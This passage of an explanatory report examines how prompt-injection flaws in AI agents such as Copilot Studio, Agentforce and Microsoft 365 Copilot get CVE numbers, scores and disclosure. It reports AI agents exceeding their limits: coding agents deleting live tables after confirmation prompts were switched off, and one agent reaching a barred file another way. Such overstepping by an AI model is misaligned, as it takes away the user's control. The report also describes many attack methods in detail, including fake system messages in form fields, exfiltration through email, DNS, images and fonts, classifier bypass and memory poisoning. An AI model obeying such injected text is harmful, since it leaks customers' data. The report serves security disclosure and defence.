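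Three more choices describe the damage. The attacker can obtain all the customer records, so the loss of confidentiality is high, with a weight of 0.56. Nothing in the database changes and the service keeps running, so integrity and availability score zero. The damage figure is therefore 0.56 times 6.42, or 3.595. The last choice is "scope", meaning whether the damage spreads beyond the component responsible for the flaw. If it doesn't, the score is the sum of the two figures, 7.482, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5, in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

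The finder and the vendor can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about several of these choices:

| Change to the scoring | Reason someone might give | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 7.5, High |
| An employee must take part | The agent reads an entry only after a member of staff opens it | 6.5, Medium |
| The attack is complex | The injection works only some of the time | 5.9, Medium |
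| Both of these | Both reasons apply | 5.3, Medium |
| Scope changes, with some loss of integrity | The damage reaches the customer database, where the agent can also alter some records | 9.3, Critical |

Complexity is probably the hardest choice to settle for an agent, because CVSS doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. A vendor could argue that an injection which works one time in 20 depends on luck outside the attacker's control. The finder could reply that anyone can submit the form 100 times. Employee involvement is also arguable when reading new entries is somebody's job. The score also depends on the CVSS version. The site cve.yack.one, which collects CVE records, lists the Operator flaw at 6.5 under version 3 and 6.9 under version 4.

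Finders who have AI write their reports may get a higher severity score than the facts support. At a forum the CVE Program held in July, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models tend to inflate severity when asked for a single number (CVE Program, 2026). They may do better if they judge each CVSS choice separately against its definition. Another speaker, Obinna Okeke, had found that models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at picking the exact CWE entry.

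An independent score could help settle such disagreements, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used to add one to most records in its National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would score only flaws known to be under attack, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in certain critical software, according to the security blog flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry* (2026). A flaw in a widely used Microsoft product may still qualify. If the flaw is in a small company's email agent, customers may only ever see the score that came with the original record.

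### How often a report ends in a CVE number

Nobody publishes an overall attack success rate for AI agents. The best available figures come from *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that read and manage email. The attack is an ordinary email that imitates a technical message from the mail system, leading the agent to treat the attacker's request as the fix for a mailbox problem. In controlled tests it worked in 353 of 480 attempts (about 74%), compared with 5% to 8% for older injection methods. It also succeeded at least once against each of 63 real email applications.

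Wu and colleagues reported the problem to the makers of the 63 applications and of four frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. Only 22 of these 67 vendors acknowledged the risk, made up of all four framework makers and 18 application makers. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, possibly for fewer than 16 vendors, because one vendor can have several numbered flaws. Some reports were still under review, so the count may rise.

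The vendors had not fixed the numbered flaws when the paper came out, so Wu and colleagues withheld the 16 CVE numbers to keep attackers from using them to pick targets. This was a reasonable precaution, but it defeats most of the purpose of a CVE number. Users of these email agents can learn from the paper that the attack works, but can't look up whether their own product has one of the numbered flaws.

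The study also shows why such a flaw can pass the CVE tests. Wu and colleagues traced it to the lack of a check with the mail server that the supposed fault was real, which none of the toolkits they examined performed. When they added that check and limited what the agent could do in response, the attack failed in all 480 trials. The missing check gives a CNA a specific omission to record, even if it might hesitate to assign a number to a flaw described only as a model acting on false information.

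For comparison, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its AI has found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had patched 629 of them. The findings had received 733 identifiers (CVE numbers or GitHub's own advisory numbers), about one for every seven reports. A low rate therefore isn't unique to agents, but this figure is a poor guide to how often prompt injections will get an identifier, because most of these flaws are of a different kind and some of the reports may be false alarms.

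### Danger without a defective product

Salomon and colleagues describe a danger that the CVE rules deliberately exclude. In their example, three developers had turned off the confirmation prompts in their coding agents because the prompts slowed them down. Their computers also held credentials for the company's live databases. During routine debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from live systems. Both were temporary tables that the developers had made and meant to rebuild, so the company lost nothing. But no safeguard would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table.

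No product in this case was defective. The developers had chosen a non-default setting, and under the CVE rules such a choice, if well understood, should not count as a vulnerability. Salomon and colleagues call this kind of situation an "agentic posture vulnerability" and propose that companies open an internal record for it. To qualify, the arrangement has to persist, apply to tasks the company expects the agent to do, and allow the agent to cause a serious consequence. That consequence must also exceed what the agent was meant to do, lack a required check, or leave too little evidence for an investigation. The record would list an owner, the affected agents and the credentials involved, and it would stay open until somebody had removed the danger or formally accepted it.

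The example shows the advantage over ordinary alerts. A security team could investigate each deletion, find it harmless and close the alert, while leaving in place the arrangement that allowed the deletions. But companies may not need a new category for this. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they build on existing work on excessive permissions and misconfiguration, and that they have no data on how common the problem is. The records behind their example are confidential, so nobody else can check it. All three work for Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for AI coding agents and could benefit if companies started tracking these exposures. They disclose this and propose tests of whether the new records would lead to more lasting repairs.

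Salomon and colleagues want ordinary product flaws to keep getting CVE numbers. The records they propose would each describe one company's arrangement of tools and permissions, so outsiders would have no use for a shared identifier.

### Separate numbers and scores for agents

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, is working with existing CNAs on ways to coordinate the handling of flaws specific to agents. It has become a CNA itself, but its initial scope covers only its own software tools, so it can't assign CVE numbers to flaws in Copilot Studio or Claude Code.

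The AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the software security non-profit OWASP, adds factors such as an agent's autonomy and use of tools to a CVSS score. These factors address a gap in CVSS, which treats an agent that can only read a calendar much like one that can also move money until someone works out the worst outcome. They also give finders and vendors more to disagree about. Salomon and colleagues list similar considerations for setting priorities but don't claim to have a validated score.

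A separate series of agent numbers would have a larger drawback. If the contact-form flaw had both a CVE number and an agent number, someone would have to record that they referred to the same flaw, and any scanner without that link would either miss it or count it twice. CNAs already have to prevent duplicates within the CVE system. In July 2026, ENISA appointed a new CNA beneath its own Root, and *Policy Pulse* warned that coordination between two active Roots was no longer a hypothetical problem. Those Roots at least use the same number format and rules, which an agent-specific series might not share with CVE.

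The existing rules don't exclude AI agents, which weakens the case for a separate series of numbers. A CNA can't refuse a number just because a product uses AI, and a flaw in a hosted agent can get a number with a tag. Problems in agents go without numbers mainly because vendors choose not to assign them or because the behaviour isn't a security flaw. A new series would do little about a reluctant vendor unless someone else had the authority to issue the number, and a Root can already arrange that for a public flaw.

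### AI companies as finders

AI is also adding to the number of flaws that need CVEs. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself, several companies began using such models to search important software for flaws. Epoch AI (2026) found that the number of new high- and critical-severity CVEs in June was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the announcement.

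The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial that lets leading AI developers assign numbers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products. Before assigning a number, a company must check that the supplier is neither a CNA nor listed by the program under another CNA. If the product's security policy names a different CNA, the company has to work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make it impossible. A company in the pilot that found a flaw in Copilot Studio would have to let Microsoft assign the number. The pilot matters more for open-source projects and small suppliers, such as many of the email-agent makers that Wu and colleagues contacted.

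When a supplier isn't a CNA, the AI company must contact the supplier and explain that it may get a number from any CNA. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company can assign the number and publish the record itself. Three days is very little time for a volunteer who maintains a project in the evenings, and publishing the record makes the flaw public. However, the company must also have a coordinated disclosure process for medium- and high-severity flaws and minimize avoidable zero-day exposure. The most sensible reading is that the company may assign the number after 72 hours but must follow its disclosure process when deciding when to publish. The CVE Program should spell this out, because an AI company in a hurry could read the rules differently.

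Companies in the pilot must also confirm each flaw with reproducible evidence and human review. They must propose a fix or other remedy where feasible, unless the maintainer has said they don't want one. They must not assign a number if the attack would work only in an unsupported installation or one with no real security relevance. When the pilot ends, the CVE Program will review the results and may extend, change or drop the arrangement.

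More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's forum on AI-assisted discovery on 30 July 2026. Many participants described sharp rises in reports, some tenfold or more, along with duplicates and well-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued against panic because CVE is a naming system and only a small share of numbered flaws need urgent attention. Daniel Larson of CISA described the strain on CNAs of last resort, which often have to decide from incomplete information about products that no other CNA covers. A finder may need one of these CNAs when a vendor refuses to number an agent flaw.

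Participants in the forum broadly supported better validation, more help for open-source maintainers and more investment in fixing flaws. They reached no clear consensus on how far to change the CVE Program itself, and the organisers had not intended to announce a policy. The organisers planned a wider survey and asked working groups to pick out specific projects. Participants mostly discussed AI that finds flaws, and mentioned prompt attacks only briefly, in written comments. They did not settle whether a hosted agent's vendor should have to get a CVE number for a prompt injection flaw that it has already fixed.

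## Capsule Security's launch with flaws in Copilot Studio and Agentforce

On 15 April 2026, a Tel Aviv startup called Capsule Security launched publicly and announced a $7 million seed round, a product for policing AI agents, and two flaws in other companies' agent platforms. It named the flaws ShareLeak, which was in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, and PipeLeak, which was in Salesforce's Agentforce. With either one, a stranger could fill in a form and get a company's agent to email customer records to an outside address, so both are real examples of the contact-form attack.

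According to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior*, Capsule published both reports "concurrent to its emergence from stealth", the period when a startup works without publicity. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Capsule timed its funding round to the disclosure. Ynetnews' *Capsule Security targets fast-growing AI agent security gap* says Capsule disclosed the flaws to demonstrate the risks. Capsule also shared the findings in advance with the trade publication CSO Online, whose *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) covered them the day Capsule published them.

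Some of the launch material was already public. It included ClawGuard, a free, open-source tool that adds a checkpoint before an agent uses one of its tools. Capsule's technology chief, Lidan Hazout, had discussed the tool on 9 February in Techstrong TV's *Securing AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft had fixed ShareLeak, the Copilot Studio flaw, in January and published a CVE record for it a week later. In April, the public first learned how the Copilot Studio attack worked and that the Agentforce flaw existed.

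### How ShareLeak worked

SharePoint is Microsoft's system for storing a company's documents and lists. A company can collect entries through a SharePoint form and have a Copilot Studio agent act on each one as it comes in.

In Capsule's demonstration, the attacker typed a fake system message into an ordinary field, such as the one for comments. System messages carry the operator's instructions to the model. According to VentureBeat, Copilot Studio joined the field's contents directly to the agent's instructions without sanitizing them, so the attacker's text looked like new instructions from the operator. The agent abandoned its original task, searched the SharePoint lists it had access to for customer data, and sent the results to the attacker through Outlook. CSO Online reported that the data included names, postal addresses and phone numbers.

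Two defences should have stopped this. Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious, but the email was still sent. The company's data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving the network, did not react because the agent used an Outlook action it was allowed to use. This second failure is harder to fix because sending email was the agent's job, and nothing about the action itself distinguished the theft from ordinary work.

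The missing separation between the form and the instructions probably also made it easier for Microsoft to assign the flaw a vulnerability number, because Microsoft could record a specific omission, as with the email agents that Wu and colleagues tested.

### What Microsoft told customers in January

Before the launch, the record for CVE-2026-21520 gave very little detail. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw in one sentence, as one that let an attacker without an account view sensitive information over a network. It classes the weakness as command injection and doesn't mention prompt injection, SharePoint or Capsule. Microsoft did add the tag for hosted services, so customers knew they had nothing to install.

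The record's version field contains only a dash, where Microsoft could have given dates. Without dates, customers couldn't tell from it how long the service had been exposed.

Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVSS score of 7.5, with the same eight choices that produced 7.5 in the contact-form example. That score counts as High on the CVSS scale, but Capsule's launch material called the flaw "critical". Both labels are correct, because Microsoft also assigns its own severity rating. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's data, lists that rating as "Critical" beside the CVSS score. ShareLeak meets Microsoft's test for the rating because the victim didn't have to do anything. Capsule hadn't exaggerated, but a reader who saw "critical" in the news and assumed a CVSS score of 9 or more would have been wrong.

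The same page gives an estimated 1.4% chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Security teams use these statistical estimates to decide which patches to install first, so the figure makes little sense for a hosted service that the vendor has already repaired.

Capsule called it "highly unusual" for Microsoft to assign a CVE number to a prompt injection in an agent platform. Microsoft had already assigned one to EchoLeak, a prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot, so whether the assignment was unusual depends on how narrowly one defines the category. VentureBeat can describe it as new only because it distinguishes a productivity assistant from a platform for building agents.

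### The ShareLeak calendar

| Date | Event | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Capsule finds the flaw | 0 |
| 5 December 2025 | Microsoft confirms it | 11 |
| 30 December 2025 | Microsoft reserves a CVE number | 36 |
| 15 January 2026 | Microsoft fixes the service | 52 |
| 22 January 2026 | Microsoft publishes the CVE record | 59 |
| 15 April 2026 | Capsule publishes its report and launches | 142 |

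Accounts differ on what happened on 24 November. Claw Times, a news site that summarised the coverage, says Capsule reported the flaw to Microsoft that day. VentureBeat, which Claw Times drew on, says Capsule discovered it that day, and the timeline in ThreatCluster's *Microsoft and Salesforce Address AI Agent Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities* (2026) also dates the discovery to 24 November. Discovery is the more likely reading. If so, Capsule reported the flaw between 24 November and 5 December, and Microsoft took 41 to 52 days to fix it after receiving the report.

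The fix came well within the usual 90 days. If Google's Project Zero had reported the flaw on 24 November under its 90+30 policy, it would have published the details on 14 February, 30 days after the fix. Capsule waited another 60 days, until April. Copilot Studio's customers did not need to install a patch, so the delay was not needed to protect them from the original attack.

The delay made it harder for some customers to check whether their data had been stolen. VentureBeat advised companies to search their records for signs of theft between 24 November and 15 January. By the morning of the launch, a company that keeps its logs for 90 days would have had no entries from before the day of the fix. It could have run the search in January if Microsoft or Capsule had told it then that attackers could get in through a SharePoint form.

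The suggested period is also too short, because the flaw existed before Capsule noticed it and someone else could have found it earlier. A thorough company would start from the day it connected an agent to a form.

There is no sign that anyone exploited the flaw. CISA's assessment of 24 January, attached to the CVE record, lists exploitation as "none", and Microsoft's own data lists it as not exploited. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack, which begins with submitting a form. These entries are good evidence that nobody had reported an attack, but weaker evidence that none happened, because few customers knew what to look for.

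### Was ShareLeak still a zero-day?

Help Net Security describes Capsule's two reports as "detailing zero-day vulnerabilities discovered in leading platforms". For ShareLeak, the term "zero-day" was accurate on 24 November, when neither Microsoft nor the public knew about the flaw. By 15 April, Microsoft had known for more than four months, the fix was 90 days old and the CVE record had been public for 83 days. None of CERT/CC's three definitions of a zero-day still applied. ESET's definition requires real attacks, so as far as anyone knows it never applied. Even the loose definition, any flaw that isn't public, fit poorly by then, although the method of attack was still secret.

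Capsule's announcement did also say that Microsoft had patched ShareLeak, and it gave the CVE number, so nobody who read the whole paragraph would have thought the attack still worked. The announcement uses "zero-day" to describe what Capsule's researchers had achieved, and Charles Miller's complaint that the term is a boast fits this use.

On launch day, Capsule maintained that Salesforce had not closed the route that its PipeLeak attack used. If that was right, PipeLeak was a zero-day under CERT/CC's third definition, a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. The term no longer applied to the Copilot Studio flaw, even though only that flaw had a CVE number.

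### "The data exfiltrated anyway"

VentureBeat's headline mentions Microsoft's patch before the data leak, which makes it sound as if the patch had failed. Claw Times read it that way and reported that the fix "did not fully prevent data exfiltration".

The article itself doesn't support this. The phrase comes from its account of Capsule's original tests, before the fix, in which Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request but the data left "anyway", despite the flag. VentureBeat mentions no test after 15 January. It also tells companies to check for theft only up to that date, which would be strange advice if the patch hadn't worked. CSO Online reported that Microsoft had made the change internally and that users needed to do nothing more.

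OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, also misreads the episode, classing it as harm that actually occurred. According to its explanation, which is labelled "AI generated", attackers' methods were "exploited in practice" and data escaped "despite patches". Only Capsule is known to have run the attack, so the monitor should have listed it as a hazard, its category for harm that could happen. Researchers who use such databases to count AI incidents will wrongly include this one.

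None of this proves that the fix is strong, since Microsoft may only have trained a filter to recognise Capsule's text. Zenity, another agent security company, wrote on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that Microsoft had fixed an earlier Copilot Studio injection within two months, and that the fix seemed to be mainly a classifier that blocked the reported prompt. If Capsule had retested ShareLeak with new wordings in the 90 days before its launch and published the results, customers would have learned more from them than from the word "critical".

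### How PipeLeak worked

Agentforce runs on top of Salesforce's customer database, where companies keep their leads (potential customers). Many companies' websites have a public form that turns each enquiry into a new lead.

The attacker writes instructions into this form, and Salesforce stores them with the rest of the entry. When an employee later asks the agent to review or process the lead, the agent reads the instructions as part of its task. In Capsule's demonstration, the agent then called a function that retrieves lead records and emailed the results to an outside address. The employee saw no sign that data had left the company.

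One form entry was enough to take many records. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that the testing ran into no limit: "The agent would just continue to leak all the CRM" (the customer relationship management database). A cap on how many records an agent may send at once would have been a simple safeguard. A demonstration on a test account can't show how much an attacker could take from a large company before somebody noticed.

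Unlike ShareLeak, PipeLeak depends on an employee reviewing new leads. That difference alone would lower ShareLeak's CVSS score from 7.5 to 6.5, or Medium, but Capsule considered PipeLeak critical. The gap is due more to CVSS than to either company, because CVSS gives a lower score to attacks that need a user to act, even when the attacker can count on someone doing so.

### Salesforce's answers

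Salesforce's position changed around the time of the launch. It first acknowledged the prompt injection but described the way the data got out as "configuration-specific", according to CSO Online. Customers could turn on human-in-the-loop confirmation, which makes the agent ask a person before it acts. On this view, companies whose agents emailed data to outsiders without asking had chosen to leave that setting off.

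VentureBeat, citing Capsule's research, reported that Salesforce had not assigned a CVE number or issued an advisory for PipeLeak when Capsule published. Help Net Security reported in its launch story that Salesforce had confirmed addressing the issue. Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, then reported a fuller statement from a Salesforce spokesperson, who said the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human confirmation by default for actions that send email.

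The new default weakens Salesforce's first answer, because an insecure default should count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules. If Salesforce could remove the danger by turning confirmation on for everyone, customers had been exposed because it was off by default. Salesforce can still say that a customer must first give an agent the ability to send email, but most customers presumably would, since an agent that handles sales enquiries isn't much use if it can't write to anybody.

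Salesforce had publicly made this kind of change before. In an August 2025 notice on its *Security Advisories* page, it said it had switched on confirmation for two other Agentforce actions, both of which update customers' contact details, to reduce the risk of prompt injection. It called the step proactive and gave no CVE number, although the same page lists five for flaws in Tableau, its data analysis software. Salesforce could have published a similar notice for PipeLeak with little effort, telling customers when the email default changed and whether the change reached agents they had already built. Neither point is clear from the spokesperson's statement.

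The missing date also makes it hard to judge Capsule. If Salesforce changed the default before 15 April, Capsule's report was out of date because the flaw was already closed. If Salesforce changed it afterwards, Capsule showed attackers a route that was still open for every customer who hadn't turned on confirmation. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes both flaws as patched but doesn't establish whether Salesforce's change came before Capsule's report. Publishing would have been defensible even in the worse case, because Salesforce blamed configuration and customers could protect themselves by changing a setting. Timing the warning to those customers around a funding announcement is harder to defend.

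Paz objected to the remedy. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," he told VentureBeat. That is a fair objection to approving everything, but Salesforce's new default covers email actions, and a person asked to approve an outgoing message full of other customers' records has a reasonable chance of stopping it. The main weakness of confirmation is that people tire of it, which is why the developers in the example from Salomon and colleagues had turned their prompts off. Paz also sells an automated check that would replace the human one.

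Once PipeLeak was public, Capsule could also appeal to a CVE Program Root if Salesforce refused to assign the flaw a CVE number. VentureBeat instead told customers to press Salesforce, which seems slower.

### ForcedLeak and the other ways out

Before PipeLeak, an attack called ForcedLeak had targeted Agentforce through this form. Noma Security, which also sells protection for AI systems, published it on 25 September 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), ForcedLeak affected any company that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, Salesforce's feature for public enquiry forms.

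ForcedLeak began the same way as PipeLeak. Noma's researchers put their instructions in the form's description field, which accepts 42,000 characters, and waited for an employee to ask the agent about the lead. The two attacks differed in how the data left. Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* explains that Salesforce keeps a list of outside domains that its pages may contact, and that one of them had expired. An attacker who registered that domain could receive customer data at an address that Salesforce's rules allowed.

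Noma reported the flaw on 28 July and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, 42 days after the report. The company took back the expired domain and began to enforce Trusted URLs, a list of approved addresses to which agents may send output, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Noma published 17 days after the fix.

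Noma scored ForcedLeak at 9.4, up from an initial 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Microsoft scored ShareLeak at 7.5, even though the theft required no action by an employee. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that only lets attackers read data can't score above 8.6, however easy the attack is or however far the damage spreads, so Noma must have counted some other harm as well or used another version of CVSS. The scores don't show that ForcedLeak was more dangerous, because Noma had a reason to score high as the finder and Microsoft had a reason to score low as the vendor.

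Trusted URLs did not stop PipeLeak, because the agent sent the data by email and needed no link. In September 2026, Zenity published SalesBleed, a third attack through the same form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how SalesBleed got past Trusted URLs using DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A computer has to look up a site's name before it can visit the site. An attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain can see every name looked up there, so customer data placed in a name reaches the attacker through the lookup.

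| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Noma | Capsule | Zenity |
| Published | 25 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| How the data left | Through an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | In an email from the agent | In DNS lookups |
| What Salesforce changed | Recovered the domain and enforced Trusted URLs | Required confirmation by default for email | Closed the gap in its URL checks |
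| Time from fix to publication | 17 days | Unclear | 37 days |

Each time, Salesforce blocked a different route for getting data out, but attackers could still inject prompts through the lead form. Requiring confirmation before the agent sent an email wouldn't have stopped SalesBleed, in which the agent sent none. Salesforce's approach makes some sense, because blocking a route is more dependable than filtering. But a company that heard in 2025 that Salesforce had "patched" the prompt injection in its lead form would have been badly misled about its exposure a year later.

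Paz attributes the danger to a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. Zenity lists much the same factors. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, but this is hard to do for an agent that answers enquiries. If the company lets its agent write only to the person who filled in the form, an attacker who fills in the form becomes the approved recipient. A better restriction is to let the agent open only the enquirer's record while it handles the enquiry. An injected instruction to fetch all the others would then fail, however the attacker planned to send the data out.

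### Would Capsule's product have stopped these attacks?

Capsule's product inspects an agent's tool calls before they run, using checkpoints that Copilot Studio and Claude Code both open to outside software. Small language models, which the company calls guardian agents, check whether each call fits the agent's task and block it if it doesn't. In the case of ShareLeak, the call would be an attempt to email a customer list to a stranger, when the agent's task was to process a form.

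This is a sensible place to put a check, and the failure of data loss prevention in Capsule's test supports this. A rule that permits Outlook can't separate legitimate replies from emails that send out stolen data, but a model given the agent's task might. VentureBeat's table of recommended controls lists the guardian as blocking both attacks, but it describes how the product should behave and cites no trial. Microsoft had fixed Copilot Studio by the launch, so prospective customers couldn't rerun ShareLeak against Capsule's product. Capsule could have recorded such a test before 15 January and published the result, including how often the guardian blocked legitimate emails.

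Elia Zaitsev, the technology chief of the much larger security company CrowdStrike, doubts the whole approach. "Intent analysis cannot always work," he told VentureBeat, because a model's judgement of what an agent intends varies from one run to the next. CrowdStrike prefers to record what the agent did on the machine. It sells software that does this, so Zaitsev has a commercial interest in the argument, as Paz does. Capsule's approach has another weakness. Its guardians review the history of a conversation to catch attacks spread over several harmless-looking messages, so they also read the injected text, and an attacker can write some of that text to influence them.

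A simple rule would be enough for many companies. VentureBeat suggests restricting an agent's outgoing email to the company's own domains. If the agent only has to pass form entries to colleagues, this blocks ShareLeak's email every time without relying on a model's judgment. A product like Capsule's makes most sense for agents that must email customers, since they can't use this rule.

Capsule also told VentureBeat about flaws in coding agents it declined to name. Some let an attacker plant false memories that last from one session to the next, and others let malicious code run through servers that connect the agent to outside tools. In one case, an agent barred from a file found another path to the same data. Holding back the names was right if the vendors had no fix yet. But until Capsule or the vendors publish more, customers can't tell whether they use an affected product, and the flaws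 serve mainly as a reason to buy broad protection.

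## Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. To answer an employee's question, it searches the email, chats, calendars and files that the employee has permission to open. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published a series of attacks that made this assistant, or its consumer version, send private data to an attacker. They included EchoLeak, Copirate 365, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak. Microsoft fixed these five on its own servers and gave them CVE numbers, even though customers had nothing to install.

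### EchoLeak, an attack without a click

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, found a way to steal data from Copilot with a single email. The attacker sends the email to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions, Copilot retrieves the email along with company documents and follows the instructions in it.

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim got past each of Microsoft's several defences against this. A classifier scanned incoming text for injected instructions, but it let through Aim's email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but Microsoft's filter missed some of the ways to write a link in Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format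 text.

A link needs someone to click it, so Aim had Copilot insert an image instead. A browser loads images automatically, and the address it requests can contain stolen text. Copilot's web page had a Content Security Policy that let the browser load images only from approved sites. Microsoft Teams was one of those sites, and one Teams service would fetch any outside address. The browser therefore contacted Teams, which sent the stolen text to the attacker.

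Copilot also had to pick this email out of a full mailbox. Aim wrote a long message divided into "guides" to onboarding, leave and other personnel matters, with the same instructions under each, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Aim told the "recipient" never to refer to the email, citing compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of its list of sources.

"Zero-click" here means that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes Aim's demonstration video, in which the employee still has to ask Copilot a question. This requirement is hardly an obstacle when people use Copilot every day, but it affects how such flaws are scored.

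Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January, and Techworm dates the fix to May, at least 90 days later. Aim waited for the fix before releasing any details, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and published on 11 June. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw. Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. If so, the long embargo was reasonable, because customers warned in March could have done little except stop using Copilot.

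Ravia called the technique an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside a company gets the model to use data from inside it. He argued that engineers need precise names for kinds of attack to build specific defences, and wrote that Aim had developed guardrails against this kind. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short commentary on Ravia's post, Willison (2025) saw no new pattern and no need for a new term, since a dozen products had already had the same problem. The later Copilot attacks fit Willison's description well.

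### New features, new ways out

Johann Rehberger (Wunderwuzzi), who made Claude upload a user's files, reported in 2023 that images in Microsoft's Bing Chat could be used to steal data. In autumn 2025 he noticed that Copilot had begun to show previews of web pages it had written. Microsoft removed image tags from these previews but still let them load fonts from outside sites, and a font's address can carry stolen text just as an image's can.

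*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack in which an employee opens a shared Word document and types "hi there" to Copilot. Instructions in the document make Copilot find an email containing a code, then write a web page that requests a font from a URL containing the email's contents. Copilot normally showed the page's code first and left the user to open the preview, so Rehberger added an instruction to the document for Copilot to open the preview itself.

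He also attacked Copilot's memory, which is on by default and stores facts about a user for later conversations. Instructions in the middle of a biography of Albert Einstein made Copilot store a command to leak any password the user later mentioned. A single document could therefore compromise every later conversation until the user found and deleted the entry. Microsoft reported the memory flaws fixed in December 2025 and the font flaw on 5 March 2026, 140 days after Rehberger's first report. He named the attacks Copirate 365, and the post describing them advertises no product. He received a bounty and presented the attacks at the hacking conference DEF CON in Singapore.

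Varonis, which sells data security software, has a more direct interest in such findings. Its *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a query for Copilot's company-wide search, and Copilot treated the query as instructions. It searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft's safeguard turned such image code into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's search-by-image service then fetched the attacker's address.

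Varonis also found CoSnitch, which affected Copilot Personal, the consumer product. The victim again clicks a link containing a prompt, which normally wouldn't run until the user pressed Enter. Varonis' researchers kept asking Copilot why a prompt couldn't run by itself, and in its explanation Copilot named an undocumented setting. Adding that setting to the link made the prompt run automatically. The prompt could then make Copilot read a connected Gmail or Google Drive account and send the contents out through its feature for summarising web pages, which fetches any address it receives. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes this as theft from enterprises, which is true only where employees have connected accounts containing company data to Copilot Personal.

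| Attack | Finder | Reported | Fixed | Finder published | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Aim | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | 9.3 |
| Copirate 365 (CVE-2026-24299) | Rehberger | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | After the fix, around DEF CON Singapore | 5.3 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Varonis | Varonis gives no date | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 6.5 |
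| CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) | Varonis | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Varonis gives none |
| ReLeak (three CVE numbers) | Cato | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 8.6 for one flaw |

### ReLeak and the road through Bing

Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 its researchers, including the team that discovered EchoLeak, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more attacks that begin with an unread email. Cato sells protection for companies' AI agents, so it gains if customers conclude that Microsoft's own defences are not enough. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

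One of the attacks put stolen data in an image address and had Bing fetch that address, much as SearchLeak had. Another made Copilot save a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file with a link that contained confidential data. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and in Cato's tests they sent the data out one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the file. Antipov (2026) gives these details in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"), a Russian news report.

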